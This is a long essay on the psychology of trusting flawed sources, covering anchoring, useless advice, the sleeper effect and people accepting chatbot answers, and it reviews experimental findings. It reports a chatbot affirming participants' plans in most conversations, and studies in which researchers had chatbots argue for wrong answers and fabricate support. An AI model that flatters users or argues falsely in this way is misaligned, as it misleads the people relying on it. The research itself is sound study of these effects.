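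Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But those who had talked to the chatbot pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be chance. The chatbot's higher ratings did not lead to detectably larger or smaller donations than human advice did, though the study cannot rule out a small effect.

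The advisers' suggestions help to explain this. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. Yet when Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the same model 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation it adapted to the participants, affirming what they planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that mostly agrees gives people little reason to change their answer, though the experiments on advice close to people's own answers suggest it may make them surer of it.

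## Why does a number from a worthless source still move people?

A novice's advice can deserve a little weight, but a number that carries no information deserves none. People still shift their estimates toward such numbers, a tendency psychologists call *anchoring*.

*Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Jason Collins, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. People who had seen 10 estimated 25%, and those who had seen 65 estimated 45%.

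A 55-point gap on the wheel therefore produced a 20-point gap in the estimates, 36% as large. That is close to the average for advice, where people move 39% of the way toward what they are told. The figures are not strictly comparable, because nobody in the wheel experiment gave an estimate before the spin.

The wheel matters because it seemed random, so people had no reason to lean toward its number. Collins contrasts it with asking people whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died. Someone might reasonably suppose that the questioner had a reason for picking 75, and lean toward it on purpose.

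### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the number, notice it is wrong, and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose someone thinks anything from 25% to 45% could be right. They will stop at 45% if they start from 65%, and at 25% if they start from 10%. The less someone knows, the wider the range and the stronger the anchoring.

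Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, *selective accessibility*, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. They treat anchoring as a kind of priming, in which thinking about one thing makes related things easier to recall. To decide whether the true figure is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it could be 65% and thinks of facts that would fit, such as how many countries there are in Africa. Those facts then come to mind first when the person makes their own estimate. On this account the number changes the evidence people use, whereas on the adjustment account it changes only where they start.

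The third explanation is that people stop adjusting because thinking takes time and effort. Suppose each further second of thought halves your remaining error, from 400 km to 200, then 100, then 50, and a second is worth spending only if it saves at least 75 km. You will stop when you are 100 km out, still on the anchor's side of the truth. Collins, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman argued in 2015 that anchoring and adjustment can be the best available strategy once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Unlike the other two, this explanation makes some anchoring reasonable, at least when the starting point is sensible. Collins gives the example of pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from what the three-bedroom house next door sold for.

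None of the three explanations has done well in every test. If people adjust step by step away from the anchor, hurrying them should leave them closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 participants, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint set at either twice or half the true length. Estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones, but people with a two-minute limit were no more anchored than people with no limit. The limit halved the time they took, though they did not report feeling more hurried. In another study, people who had 7 seconds per question answered in about 4 seconds instead of 10, and again the anchoring was no stronger. Across all four studies, the correlation between time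 pressure and anchoring was .02.

Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction. They still favour some form of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move away from the anchor and then partly back.

Selective accessibility has less support. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, ran five experiments and found no evidence for the theory. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, participants compared the thing they were judging with an anchor, then immediately named an example of that thing. The examples did not match the anchor, although they should have if the comparison had brought matching facts to mind.

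If people stay close to an anchor because further thought takes effort, rewarding accuracy should reduce anchoring. The evidence on this is mixed. Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 results in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* and found weaker anchoring in experiments that paid people for accuracy, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested rewards directly in a preregistered project with 1,968 people and found that they made little or no difference. Anchoring did get stronger when people had something else to think about at the same time, as the effort explanation predicts. The metastudy's results best fit adjustment and the idea that anchoring grows with uncertainty, and fit selective accessibility less well.

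### How large the effect is, and where it fades

Anchoring in general is one of the better-supported findings in psychology. Schley and Weingarten found that people who saw a high anchor gave estimates about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one, and the effect remained large after they allowed for unpublished studies. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the high anchor would give the higher estimate about 72% of the time.

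However, much of this evidence comes from numbers that were not worthless. The essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, on the forum LessWrong, examines the Many Labs project, in which psychologists around the world repeated classic experiments with about 5,000 people. They confirmed the anchoring effect, but they told participants whether a city's population was above or below a figure instead of asking them. Anyone who is told that Chicago has more than a certain number of people has learned something true about Chicago. The hints about rivers in the time-pressure studies were also true.

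The essay argues that even an ordinary anchoring question may work as a hint. Experimenters have asked people whether Mount Everest is higher or lower than 2,000 feet, and someone who doesn't know its height might assume that nobody would ask unless the answer was near 2,000. That would also explain why people who know least are the most anchored, since a hint should matter more to someone who knows little else.

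Visibly random numbers are the better test. Schley and Weingarten found that random numbers had a smaller effect than other anchors, or none. In a 2003 study, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for items such as a bottle of wine, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the exercise with 79 students, rolling dice in front of them, and found what they call "very weak anchoring effects". Ioannidis and Offerman also used dice in 2020 and found no effect.

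In 1999, Chapman and Johnson asked participants whether they had thought the anchors were informative, and about a third said yes. Anchoring was a quarter as strong among those people as among the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if social security numbers influenced people more than dice rolls because people suspect that their social security number matters somehow.

These disputes mostly concern prices, where there is no correct answer. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. In the experiments on factual estimates that most resemble consulting a bad source, researchers gave people useless advice.

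### Advice that people were told was useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, questioned the usual view that people take too little advice. They suspected that people take too much when the advice is bad enough, because it acts as an anchor. In four experiments, participants made numerical estimates and received advice that the researchers had told them was useless. Their estimates systematically moved toward it.

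Schultze, the first author, had found the same thing earlier in his doctoral dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice", 2010). He gave some participants advice from supposedly competent advisers and gave others what he described to them as random computer-generated numbers with no validity. Participants relied heavily on the supposedly competent advisers, but those given the random numbers did not completely ignore them.

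Participants might move toward useless advice on purpose, so movement alone doesn't show anchoring. They might think the advice is better than the experimenter admits, or be reluctant to reject it. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how much participants had intended to use the advice, and the movement remained. This addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, though the control is only as good as the measure of intention.

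They also found that the effect of anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was. People who use advice deliberately should rely more on better advice, and the experiments with labelled advisers showed that on average they do. Because the anchoring effect is the same for good and useless advice, it must come from something other than judging the source.

Suppose someone intends to give a good source 40% of the weight and a useless one none, and anchoring adds 5 percentage points in both cases. They will move 45% of the way toward the good source's number and 5% of the way toward the useless one's, because doubting a source removes the weight they meant to give it but doesn't reduce the effect of anchoring.

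Moving even 5% of the way toward a useless source's number can do more damage than it seems to. If people's own estimates typically miss by 100 km and the source's by 1,000 km, with independent errors, moving 5% of the way raises their typical error to 107 km, and moving 10% raises it to 135 km. If the source were as accurate as they are, it would deserve 50% of the weight, and moving 5 points further toward it would help them slightly. Anchoring therefore partly corrects people's tendency to undervalue good advice, but hurts them most when a source is wildly wrong.

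There are two reasons for caution about the 2017 result. In the dissertation, Schultze attributed part of the effect to participants misjudging how valid the random numbers were. If they thought the numbers were slightly informative, some of their movement came from a mistaken belief about the source that better information could correct. He attributed the rest to people testing whether the number could be right and recalling facts that fit it, which is essentially selective accessibility. Later failures to find that mechanism leave the movement unexplained, but don't show that the movement didn't occur.

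Hütter and Fiedler found a similar result with a different method in *Advice taking under uncertainty*. In four experiments, they presented the same numbers to some people as advice and to others as arbitrary anchors. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice but still moved toward them. People's confidence was related to how far they moved toward advice, as one would expect if they were weighing it, but not to how far they moved toward anchors. This suggests that they moved toward the anchors without regarding them as informative.

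### Does it help to warn people?

If anchoring is unintentional, telling people about it might let them correct for it. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested this by asking 408 students how many physicians the local phone book listed, which the students knew little about. Most first copied down an ID number and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. A control group saw no ID number.

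Seven groups received a warning. Some were told only that a number in their heads could influence their answers, and that they should be careful not to let this happen. Others were told that large numbers push estimates up, and some that this ID number might do so. Some groups received the warning before the ID number and others after it. One group was warned after answering and was allowed to change its answer.

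The control group's average estimate was 219 physicians. Every group that saw the ID number gave a significantly higher estimate, whatever the warning said and whenever it came. The researchers correctly warned three groups before the comparison that large numbers raise estimates, but these groups still averaged 487, 539 and 501, more than twice the control group's average. The group that had already answered lowered its average from 745 but stayed well above 219.

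The warnings had some effect. One group read a false warning that large numbers push estimates down, and its estimates averaged 641, higher than those of the three correctly warned groups. People seem to have tried to correct in the direction the warning gave, without knowing how far to go. Wilson and Brekke had argued two years earlier that people can correct a bias only if they know about it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can control their answer. A warning can supply the direction, but nobody in the experiment could supply the size, because nobody could observe what each person would have guessed without the number.

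Students also thought the warning applied mainly to others, rating the ID number's effect on other people as larger than its effect on themselves. Those who said it had not affected them at all still averaged 365, significantly above the control group.

Wanting to be accurate did not help either. In an earlier experiment in the same series, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. Students who could win the prize on the physician question were as anchored as students who were competing on a different question, though the experiment had only 58 participants and could have missed a modest difference. But when the researchers asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, an arbitrary number did not influence people who said they knew a lot about the subject, presumably because they could remember an answer.

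Later work has not settled how much warnings reduce anchoring. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, replicated three earlier studies with 657 participants and found that a warning made no detectable difference. Yet both Schley and Weingarten's pooled results and the 1,968-person metastudy found that efforts to counter anchoring reduce it. These results may be compatible, because those efforts need not be plain warnings and a smaller study can miss a small reduction. A warning probably makes a small difference at best. A later section covers the further problems raised by warnings about a source's motives, such as an adviser who gains from high estimates.

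### Does AI advice anchor people?

In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues proposed that anchoring explains why people working with an AI system often do worse than they could. They suggested that people don't explore alternatives once the system has given its answer. Their system was a statistical model much simpler than today's chatbots, but the dispute over their experiments is still relevant because it is about what counts as evidence of anchoring.

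Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, using a model's prediction and data such as past performance and study hours. The researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, and chose 15 training examples on which it was. On the main task it was right 58% of the time, because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. Workers had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which the researchers took as a sign that people adjust away from an anchor when they have time.

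In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues trained the model without three useful facts that the workers could see, such as study hours, so it was right about 60% of the time. On the students the model got wrong, workers who predicted alone did better than workers who had its help. They concluded that anchoring had harmed the assisted workers' performance.

Collins objects that the workers were acting sensibly on what they knew. Their mistake was to believe the researchers, who had told them that the model was 85% accurate, a figure the training examples had confirmed. Take a worker who is 65% sure that a student will pass when the model predicts a fail. By Bayes' rule, if the model is right 85% of the time, the chance of a pass drops to 25%, and the worker should switch. At 60% accuracy the chance is still 55%, so the worker should not switch.

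He adds that if assisted workers do worse when the model is wrong, they should do better when it is right, and they did. Every change that made workers follow fewer wrong predictions also made them follow fewer right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The effect of time does not show adjustment either, because workers with longer to think might have found more reasons to overrule a model they followed by default. Röseler and colleagues' null results on time pressure weaken this evidence further, since they suggest that extra time does not reliably reduce anchoring even in the standard tasks.

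Collins then argues that people more often follow AI systems too little than too much. He cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He also reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people could alter a model's forecasts, and found that in one group their changes made the forecasts worse. His case is strong for systems that are better than their users, but it is less relevant to people who doubt a system, rightly or wrongly, and move toward its answer anyway. It also shows only that the experiments could not detect anchoring in Rastogi's workers, not that there was none.

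An experiment earns the word "anchoring" by producing a result that deliberate use would not. The three manipulations discussed so far differ in whether they can do this:

| What the researcher does | If people use the number deliberately | If the number anchors them |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people that the number is random | They ignore it | They still move toward it |
| Raises the source's stated accuracy | They move further | The anchored part of their movement stays the same |
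| Makes the source wrong without telling them | They follow it into error | They follow it into error |

Rastogi and colleagues relied on the last of these, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Schultze and colleagues used the first and examined the second.

To run the test with a chatbot, researchers would also need to record people's first estimates, ask how accurate they think the chatbot is, and work out how much weight its answer deserves if they are right. Someone who thinks the chatbot's typical error is twice their own should move 20% of the way to its answer, if the errors are independent. If they move 30%, the extra 10 points could come from anchoring, but also from politeness or poor arithmetic. To narrow this down, researchers could have the same people watch a computer draw random numbers, some above their estimates and some below. If people moved toward those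 numbers too, anchoring would be a good explanation for at least part of the extra 10 points.

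## Why does a source keep its influence after people have doubted it?

An anchor shifts people's estimates within seconds, whether or not they believe the number, but a claim from a doubted source can keep influencing people for weeks. They may forget where the claim came from, remember but not think to apply their doubt to it, or notice that something is wrong and go along with it anyway. Reminding people of the source helps only if they had forgotten it.

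### Losing track of where a claim came from

*Source credibility* is how expert and how honest people take a source to be. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students four short articles on questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. The text stayed the same, but some students saw a respected source named at the end and others saw a disreputable one. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

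Hovland and Weiss calculated net opinion change by subtracting the share of opinions that moved away from an article's conclusion from the share that moved toward it. The net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. On the future of cinemas, however, the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, had slightly more influence than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% against 12.9%, with about 30 readers each). Students also learned almost as much from articles by distrusted sources, answering 81.5% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 84.0% for trusted sources.

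Material that people remember but reject may influence them later. During the Second World War, Hovland and other psychologists found that an army film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days, and they called such a delayed gain the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss therefore questioned their students again after four weeks. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculate that opinions moved further toward the distrusted sources on all four topics, by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations. Only 61 students were present at every session, so each gain is too uncertain to rule out no change.

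Hovland and Weiss had expected students to forget who wrote the articles, but many still remembered the distrusted sources. They concluded that the link between the source and the message had weakened. Someone might remember reading *Pravda* on submarines, and remember an argument about submarines, without connecting the two.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets from 24 reports. People who had read a message along with a reason to doubt it agreed with it slightly more at a later test, by 0.08 standard deviations on average, but so did people who had read no message. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the same period. The gap between doubted and trusted sources therefore narrows mostly because trusted sources lose influence.

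Doubt also never fully cancelled the messages' effect. Right after reading, people who had a reason for doubt still agreed with the message 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not seen it.

People became more persuaded over time when the arguments were convincing on their own, the reason for doubt came after the arguments, and people had the knowledge or motivation to think them through. The average gain was 0.25 standard deviations. When the reason for doubt came first, there was no gain.

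According to persuasion researchers, a reader who knows from the start that a source is poor may pay little attention to its arguments, so they have little influence later. A reader who learns about the source only after working through an argument discounts it at first, but may remember the argument for longer than the reason for doubting it. Eleven data sets recorded how many people could recall that reason at the later test, and in ten of them fewer than 10% could. Persuasion increased more over time where fewer people remembered the reason.

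Chatbot users normally know what they are consulting before they read its answer, and that order produced no sleeper effect. The risk is greater for someone who learns only after reading a persuasive article that a chatbot wrote it or that the journal has withdrawn it. In these studies, notes declaring a message false always came after the message, and those messages became more persuasive over time by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for messages from untrustworthy sources.

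Some of this delayed influence may be reasonable, because a writer's dishonesty is a poor reason to reject an argument that readers can judge without relying on the writer's word. But most of the studies compared opinions before and after a delay without assessing whether the arguments were good. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017) describe a less reasonable effect, in which weak arguments from credible sources become more persuasive with time. They suggest that this happens when people pay attention to the source rather than the arguments.

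Repetition alone can make a claim seem true, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. *fMRI Evidence for the Role of Recollection in Suppressing Misattribution Errors* describes an experiment in which Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) showed people obscure statements labelled true, labelled false or left unlabelled. People later rated statements from sources they knew to be false as truer than new statements, unless those sources were especially memorable. Begg and colleagues concluded that these ratings depend both on recalling that the source was false, which takes deliberate effort and can fail, and on the statement's familiarity, which people sense without effort.

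People also pick up false facts from stories they know to be fiction. In three experiments reported in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio had students read short stories that contained errors about the world, then answer general-knowledge questions. Some students gave the stories' errors as answers. Easier stories did not reduce this, though they should have left students more attention for spotting errors. Students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated some. Marsh and Fazio concluded that readers don't check fiction for accuracy unless something keeps prompting them to.

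People can learn from a story they know is made up, since novelists usually get the name of a capital city right. The students mistakenly treated every background detail as equally reliable. Chatbot users can make the same mistake when they check an answer's main claim but accept the dates and names around it unchecked.

### Holding a doubt without applying it

The novelist Michael Crichton described a different lapse in a 2002 talk, *Why Speculate?*. You notice that a newspaper article has misrepresented a subject you know well, then turn to a subject you know little about and read as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect because he had once discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

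The idea is popular, but Crichton offered it as an anecdote, without data, and no well-known experiment seems to test it directly. Such an experiment would show people a source's mistakes on a subject they know, then measure how much they rely on it for a subject they don't know, compared with people who never saw the mistakes.

Related evidence is mixed. The news users CNTI interviewed had often caught a chatbot in an error and kept using it. But people who have just seen an algorithm fail often avoid it afterwards, and Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Crichton's reader might also be right to keep trusting the newspaper's foreign pages. A newspaper can be poor on physics and good on foreign affairs, so an error about physics should reduce trust in the foreign pages only to the extent that the two desks share editors, habits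 and standards.

A reader can also end up trusting a source again, as Crichton describes, without forgetting anything. In most of the earlier calculations, the source's accuracy was known and only the claim was in doubt. Bayesian models of testimony, such as those in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), treat both as uncertain, so your view of one can change your view of the other.

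Suppose a source is either good, giving the right answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, or worthless, answering at random. You think there is a 30% chance it is good. You ask it something you are already 80% sure of, and it agrees with you. A good source would agree 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a worthless one 50% of the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.74 ÷ 0.5, or 1.48, which raises the chance from 30% to 39%. Your confidence in the claim also rises, from 80% to 87%.

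When a source you doubt disagrees with you, your trust in it falls more than your confidence in your own answer. If the source had disagreed with you here, the chance that it is good would have dropped to 18%, while your confidence in your answer would have dropped only to 71%.

The effects add up over a conversation or a newspaper:

| What happens | Chance that the source is good |
|---|---|
| You begin with a low opinion of it | 30% |
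| It gives five answers you already thought 80% likely | 75% |
| You catch it in a definite error | 38% |
| It gives four more answers you thought 80% likely | 74% |

You have checked only one of these ten answers, and it was wrong. Four plausible answers then restored nearly all of the source's influence on you, although you never forgot the error.

People seem to reason in both directions between a source and its claims. Peter Collins, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018) that people spontaneously revised their view of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was, and gave claims less weight when they thought the source unreliable.

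Whether plausible answers should restore trust in a source depends on how bad sources go wrong. In the example, a worthless source often gives answers that sound unlikely, so a run of likely ones is evidence that the source isn't worthless. But if a bad source gave the likely-sounding answer 74% of the time, as often as a good one does, no number of plausible answers would change the odds that the source is good. Language models learn to produce likely text, and their mistakes often sound as plausible as their correct answers, so chatbot users have less reason than newspaper readers to regain trust because the answers sound plausible. Catching an error should still count fully against the chatbot.

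### Seeing the problem and letting it stand

Many psychologists describe judgment as a fast intuition that slower reasoning may then correct. On the usual account, a mistake survives because people never notice it. *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (Risen, 2016) uses the term *acquiescence* for cases where people notice the mistake and let it stand.

Risen's main subject is superstition in people who know better. In earlier experiments, she and Thomas Gilovich found that people judged a lottery ticket more likely to win if they had traded it away, although most adults know that trading cannot affect the draw. That result shows a superstitious intuition, but not that people noticed the error while making it.

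Gambling experiments give cleaner evidence. Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein (1994) let people win money by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. Many chose a bowl with, for example, 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance because there were more red beans. Daniel Walco and Jane Risen (2017) tested whether people can notice an error without correcting it, and found that some people chose an option even after identifying another as the rational choice.

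The stakes in these experiments are small, so people lose little by acquiescing. If the prize is a dollar, choosing the 7% bowl over the 10% bowl costs three cents on average, which someone might pay to avoid a nagging feeling. People may also tell an experimenter which choice is supposed to be rational without being convinced that it is.

Acquiescing to a chatbot would also be slightly different. The gamblers gave in to a strong intuition of their own, whereas a user who pastes in an answer they half doubt gives in to an outside source, often to save time, and may not feel that the answer is right at all. Risen suggests that her account could apply beyond magical thinking, but extending it to advice would require evidence that users notice errors and let them through.

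### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on people accepting wrong answers. It uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, as distinct from using the system to help with one's own reasoning.

In three experiments, people solved seven puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open a chat window with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either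 way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

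The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have given them anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because it compares people with and without the chatbot on the same puzzles.

Following the chatbot was also a reasonable policy in this experiment. If its right and wrong answers were equally common, people with access to it got about 51% right, 5 points more than people working alone. A chatbot that is right half the time does slightly better on these puzzles than the average participant. Participants also could not have known that the researchers had sabotaged it, and had probably seen ordinary chatbots do well on such questions. Their errors, like those of the workers who followed a model that researchers had called 85% accurate, do not show that they failed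 to weigh the source.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of its correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

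The incentives helped people at least as much when they worked without the chatbot. On the one puzzle that everybody worked on alone, accuracy was 64.2% among those with incentives and feedback and 42.4% in the control group. With the chatbot available, the group with incentives and feedback got 63.3% right, so it gave them no detectable advantage. In the control group, it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6%. A source that is wrong half the time can therefore help people when they aren't trying hard, but may stop helping once they try harder.

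The third experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Payment might have motivated people to correct errors they would otherwise have accepted, and feedback might have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment comes close to a test of Gell-Mann amnesia, since people marked wrong after copying an answer had seen the chatbot make a mistake. But the average also includes puzzles they solved before they saw its first mistake, so it can't show how well they applied that lesson to later puzzles.

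Shaw and Nave did not ask people whether they had noticed the chatbot's errors, but they did measure confidence. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, and those who had received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident. In the third, people rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Someone who noticed a mistake and let it stand would presumably feel less sure, so most of the people who followed wrong answers probably believed them rather than acquiescing.

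In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy but did not detectably change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got only 12.1% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong.

General doubt about AI did offer some protection. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI less opened the chatbot less often, followed fewer of its wrong answers, and got more puzzles right when it was wrong. People who did better on a short reasoning test also followed fewer wrong answers. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have trusted AI less because they had just seen it make a mistake.

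### Deciding whether to check

Users who can't spot an error by reading an answer can still find it by checking other sources. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied what makes people check. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three of the six. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

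Most people did not seem to apply their doubts answer by answer. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, 63 on none, and only 54 on some. Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the user. In their study, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary web page. This seems at odds with Pyae's survey, where trust and checking were almost unrelated. Pyae asked people about their habits, whereas Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did on one task, with a search button in front of them. They call the trust they measured "prior trust", but they measured it after the task, so finding errors while checking may have lowered the trust people reported.

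Doubt about a particular question also had some effect. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. When they thought it was hard, they were more likely to visit ordinary web pages and much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer, which helped them when the chatbot was wrong and hurt them when it was right. General trust had the opposite pattern, and its effects cancelled out across all six questions, so it had no detectable effect on overall accuracy.

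The chatbot's manner may have mattered too. Participants who saw a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, agreed with wrong answers more often than those who saw the neutral version. The difference was modestly significant (p = .03), and the warm group was not detectably less accurate.

Checking other sources did not reliably help either. Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were not detectably more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Visiting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy overall, but not detectably so on the questions the chatbot got wrong. This is partly because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer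 is a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a kind of animal and not a single one. A participant who doubted that answer and searched the web could easily find pages that seemed to confirm it.

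## What do people learn from using a flawed source again and again?

Someone who consults the same source for months could learn both how far to rely on it and enough about the subject to answer better on their own. In experiments, people struggle to judge a source's reliability unless somebody tells them which answers were wrong. But they can learn a good deal about a subject from a source whose answers are often far off.

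### Five conversations with the same adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people dealt with the same adviser five times. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions were hard, and the students got only 49% right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI chatbot that has since been retired, in text conversations of up to five minutes.

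The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, half the time with others, and never with the rest. The students knew it only as "an advisor" that might not always be correct. After each conversation they gave a final answer and then learned the right one.

The fifth question measured reliance. The researchers picked one that the student was very unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer. Students gave the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched without any advice, since they were close to guessing.

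Afterwards, the students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. The always-wrong adviser averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Most of the students who rated it that low had just taken its answer.

The contradiction is milder than it looks. The students gave their ratings after the fifth question, so they had seen one more result than when they chose their answer to it. They were also very unsure of that answer. On the fourth question, where they had started out confident, the always-wrong adviser persuaded only 35% of the students who disagreed with it, down from 56% on the first. Only 37 students had this adviser, so the true figure for the fifth question could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

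Whether it was sensible to follow the adviser depends on how accurate the students first thought it was. Suppose a student initially thinks every accuracy rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After the adviser gets four out of four questions wrong, the student should expect its next answer to be right one time in six. On a two-choice question, the adviser's answer is then strong evidence for the other option. A student who is 60% sure of an answer, as these students roughly were, should become about 88% sure when the adviser disagrees.

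But suppose the student starts out believing that such advisers are right 90% of the time, as firmly as if that belief rested on ten earlier answers. After four failures, the student should still expect the adviser to be right 64% of the time. If the adviser then disagrees with the student, the student's confidence should fall from 60% to 46%, which is just low enough to justify switching.

### What happens without feedback

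In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without learning the right answers. On the fifth question, they took the always-right adviser's answer 90% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's 89%. They thought the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others, but this had no detectable effect on whose answers they took.

The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. It also made the fifth question harder for the adviser, which now had to talk students out of the correct answer they were surest of, with an average confidence of 95. Some students had a conversation, as before, and others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table gives the share who ended up with the adviser's wrong answer:

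| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

When students got feedback, an adviser's record made a large difference to how much they relied on that adviser. Without feedback, they relied on the two advisers about equally, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

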